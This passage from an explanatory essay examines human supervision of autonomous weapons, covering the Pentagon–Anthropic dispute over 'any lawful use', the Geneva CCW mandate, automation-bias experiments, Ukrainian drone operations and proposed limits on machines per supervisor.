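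The command does not exist yet. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could establish it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress. A new headquarters would not change what the directive requires, but it would probably increase the number of machines, and with it the number each supervisor has to watch.

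### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contract's bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

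In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for this purpose would endanger American troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might become critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

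The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation intended to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The president's June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. According to Mondaq, it requires agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they rely on.

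By their own accounts, neither side was then proposing to put Claude in charge of a weapon with no human involved. They disagreed about who could later decide otherwise. Fully autonomous weapons can be lawful, and the directive allows them after review, so a contract for "any lawful use" would allow Claude's use in them whenever the Pentagon changed its mind. The Pentagon had a fair point, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A contract restriction is also a weak safeguard if another supplier will sign without it.

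Amodei's claim about reliability is easier to assess. Leading models misread everyday social scenes in the 2026 tests, which supports the claim, at least for weapons that would have to judge people.

### What states agreed in Geneva

States have also disagreed about whether limits on autonomous weapons should be binding. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. According to Anews, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

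The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Israel as another leading objector. The American government does not support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient.

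Most of the countries in Geneva wanted binding rules. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots described the conference's result as a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and pointed out that a binding instrument was still possible.

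The experts will have to agree on what human judgement requires, but even allies phrase it differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, lists three official wordings among Australia's coalition partners.

The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. One of its officials, Cordula Droege, told reporters that the ICRC did not want to ban all autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

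The ban on machines targeting people would remove the supervisor's hardest task, which is to check within seconds whether a machine has chosen the right man, because a person would have chosen him. A supervisor could still fail to stop a gun that mistook an airliner for a missile. The proposal would also prevent an army from using a machine against people even where tests showed that it made fewer mistakes than soldiers, which would be a loss if the American argument is correct. A treaty would not bind states that refused to join it.

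### How people respond to a machine's advice

Under any of these rules, a supervisor contributes judgement only if she is willing to disagree with the machine when it is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking "automation bias".

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that pointed out important events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were accurate.

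Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to a decision in war in two experiments published in 2024, with 135 and 423 participants. People briefly saw pictures marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, then had to decide from memory whether one of the pictures had shown an enemy and whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave a random assessment, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their judgement about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, and their accuracy fell substantially.

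This kind of deference would remove most of the benefit of a supervisor. In the earlier checkpoint example, the detector wrongly flagged about 20 of every 1,000 people. Suppose a supervisor working alone would recognise 18 of those 20 as harmless. If she defers to the detector on 60 per cent of the 18, she approves attacks on about 11 of them as well as on the two she would have misjudged anyway, so about 13 harmless people are shot instead of two.

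That is probably too pessimistic for a trained supervisor. The participants had seen each picture only for a moment, so they had good reason to doubt their memories, and nobody had told them that the robot was guessing. Professionals seem to do better. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of computer aids in health care and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, compared with no advice.

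Familiarity with AI may not keep people from trusting it too much until they know a good deal about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a machine. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Giving an army's supervisors a half-day introduction to the software might therefore make them more likely to trust it too much.

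A very reliable machine is also harder to supervise. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system looked for engine faults. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it varied. In a follow-up, people who only had to watch for faults missed hardly any. So the volunteers missed faults partly because they had other work to do and partly because they trusted the machine.

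In a later experiment by Skitka's group, crews of two made as many of these errors as people working alone. Students did make fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. A supervisor who expects an investigator to ask why she approved an attack might therefore make better decisions, and her answers could help the investigator understand them afterwards.

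### Supervision in Ukraine

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief uses Ukraine to argue that human supervision in an army can become mostly a formality. Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People check the results and decide what to attack. The article predicts that tired analysts will start approving recommendations they have no time to examine.

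Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each. At 20 seconds each, two people could do it. An army at war can probably find 50 analysts, so the volume alone does not make careful checking impossible. But the volume makes it tempting to use only two, and a lorry may drive off before a careful analyst has finished checking it.

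The article describes the pressure on Ukrainian analysts but gives no figures for how long they take or how often they reject a recommendation. The best-known account of analysts giving in to such pressure comes from Gaza. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli army said its analysts checked every target independently.

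Some Ukrainian weapons are designed to attack without a person approving each target. The Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy a Russian drone in the air without human approval. If a person had to approve each interception during a mass attack, some drones would get through and kill people on the ground. But as with Omand's warship, the targets carry no people, so the argument does not apply to a stranger at a barrier.

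Full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief. Drones more often use partial autonomy to navigate through jamming or to steer themselves over the last stretch towards a target. In the second case, an operator has usually picked the target before the link fails, so a person has judged it. But the situation can change after that judgement. A drone that locks on to a vehicle from 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to arrive. If a child runs up to the vehicle in that time, an operator who has lost the link cannot call off the attack.

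Remote control has not kept operators safe either. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week to a Russian unit that hunts them. Ukraine's defence minister wants operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants drones that need no operator. Armed ground robots held one front-line position for 45 days under remote control, so infantry can sometimes stay out of danger without full autonomy. But there are few civilians on a trench line, so this does not show how well a remote operator judges them.

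### Judging a stranger through a camera

Shay complained in 2010 that a robot's camera showed its operator less than he could see with his own eyes. Better cameras have reduced the problem, but the operator must still choose between a detailed view and a wide one.

A person with normal eyesight can make out details about one sixtieth of a degree across, which is roughly 9 millimetres at a distance of 30 metres. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a view 60 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 16 millimetres at that distance, so the picture is coarser than what a sentry would see. If the operator zooms in until the view is 10 degrees wide, each pixel covers less than 3 millimetres. She can then probably tell a telephone from a grenade, but she sees a strip of road only about 5 metres wide and may miss a woman beside the road shouting that the driver is deaf. A second camera would help if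 the operator had time to look at both pictures.

The stranger also learns less from a robot than from a human sentry. A driver can see where a sentry is looking and whether she is angry or bored, and he can ask her what she wants. A robot gives him few of these clues unless its operator deliberately supplies them, as Ukrainian drone pilots do when they move the drone up and down to acknowledge a surrender. The operator's warnings also arrive late. If the picture and the operator's reply take two seconds in total to travel, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 metres before the warning reaches the driver.

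Distance also has advantages. A remote operator can use a thermal camera, replay what she has seen and ask a colleague or a lawyer. She is also in no physical danger, which should remove the fear that made the Dutch police officers shoot people who were surrendering.

An American attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010 suggests that these advantages are not always enough. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed it the following year. A Predator crew in Nevada spent hours watching three vehicles drive towards a team of American special forces. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported seeing children. The crew doubted it, and the report that reached the troops played down the sightings of children. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead and Afghan elders counted 23, all civilians. An army investigation criticised the crew's reporting as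 inaccurate and unprofessional.

The crew in Nevada were not in danger, but they believed that the soldiers on the ground were. They also expected to see insurgents, and for a long time they interpreted the evidence that way. Soldiers at a roadblock might have made the same mistake, but they could have stopped the first vehicle and looked inside, where they would have seen the women and children within a minute.

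### Are two heads better than one?

Supporters of human-machine teams hope to combine the machine's speed with a person's understanding. They often call such a team a centaur, a term from chess tournaments in which people played with the help of computers. Scharre has recommended such teams for war. Sparrow and his colleague Adam Henschke doubt that the human will stay in charge. They wrote in 2023 that future teams might be more like minotaurs, with the machine as the head and soldiers carrying out its decisions.

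In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published the broadest evidence on teams of people and AI, combining 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone. The gap came mostly from tasks in which people had to choose between options. Teams tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

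Few of these experiments resembled a checkpoint, and their results varied widely around the average. Still, the finding suggests that routinely adding a supervisor to every weapon is a mistake. A supervisor who second-guesses a machine's estimate of an incoming missile's speed will probably do harm. She is more likely to help with interpreting people's behaviour, because current models are much worse at it, but whether she can depends on how the work is organised.

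### Limits that leave time to judge

Rules could require armies to keep the supervisor's job manageable. The ICRC has proposed limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its use. It has also proposed effective supervision by someone who can step in.

A limit on the *number of machines per person* addresses overload. Suppose each robot at a set of checkpoints raises an alarm six times an hour, at random moments, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to examine each one:

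| Robots per supervisor | Chance that she is busy when an alarm comes | Average wait before she looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 1 second |
| 5 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

(If ρ is the share of her time that alarms take up and *t* is the time each one needs, the average wait is ρ*t* ÷ 2(1 − ρ).)

As robots are added, the wait for the supervisor grows slowly at first and then very fast, so an army that doubles their number because supervision has gone well so far may end up with no supervision at all. The number she can supervise also depends on how fast someone approaches. A man on foot takes 90 seconds to walk the last hundred metres, so a supervisor with ten robots will usually reach his case in time. A car covers the same distance in seven seconds, which is less than she needs to examine one alarm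 from one robot. Giving her fewer robots is therefore not enough against cars, and the army also has to slow the traffic with barriers or have the robot hold fire until she has decided.

Limits on *time and area* address a different problem, which is that a commander who activates a weapon has to foresee what it will meet. Suppose an unforeseen event, such as a wedding or a column of refugees, occurs at a given crossroads once every ten days on average. A gun that is active there for four hours has a chance of just under 2 per cent of meeting such an event. Over 30 days the chance is 95 per cent, and for ten guns at separate crossroads it is about 15 per cent in four hours. Short missions in small areas let the commander's judgement about the place hold until the weapon switches off. They also remove part of the appeal of autonomous weapons, which is that they can wait for weeks where no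 soldier could.

Limiting the types of target a weapon can attack makes the supervisor's decision easier. She can usually tell from a picture whether something is a tank, but she cannot see what a person intends. She therefore has less to judge when a weapon attacks only tanks than when it attacks people, although tank crews can also surrender. This is the practical case for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, apart from any argument about dignity.

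None of these limits stops a supervisor from approving everything out of habit. An army could test for this by slipping false recommendations into her work, with no live weapon attached, and counting how many she rejects. Airport security services sometimes test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. If the supervisor approved most of the false recommendations, her commander would know that the supervision had become a formality, and could give her fewer machines or more time. Planting more errors in some hours than in others would also make the machine's reliability seem to vary, and people in Parasuraman's experiment caught more faults when reliability varied.

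When a supervisor responds too late, the outcome depends mostly on whether the gun needs approval to fire or fires unless vetoed. An army could require approval for a gun that faces people. Jamming, overload or inattention would then stop the gun from firing, but an enemy who could jam the link could also walk past the gun. An army could accept that risk where a few soldiers are close enough to take over. Where the gun stands alone, its commander will want it to fire without approval, but nobody will be there to correct its mistakes.
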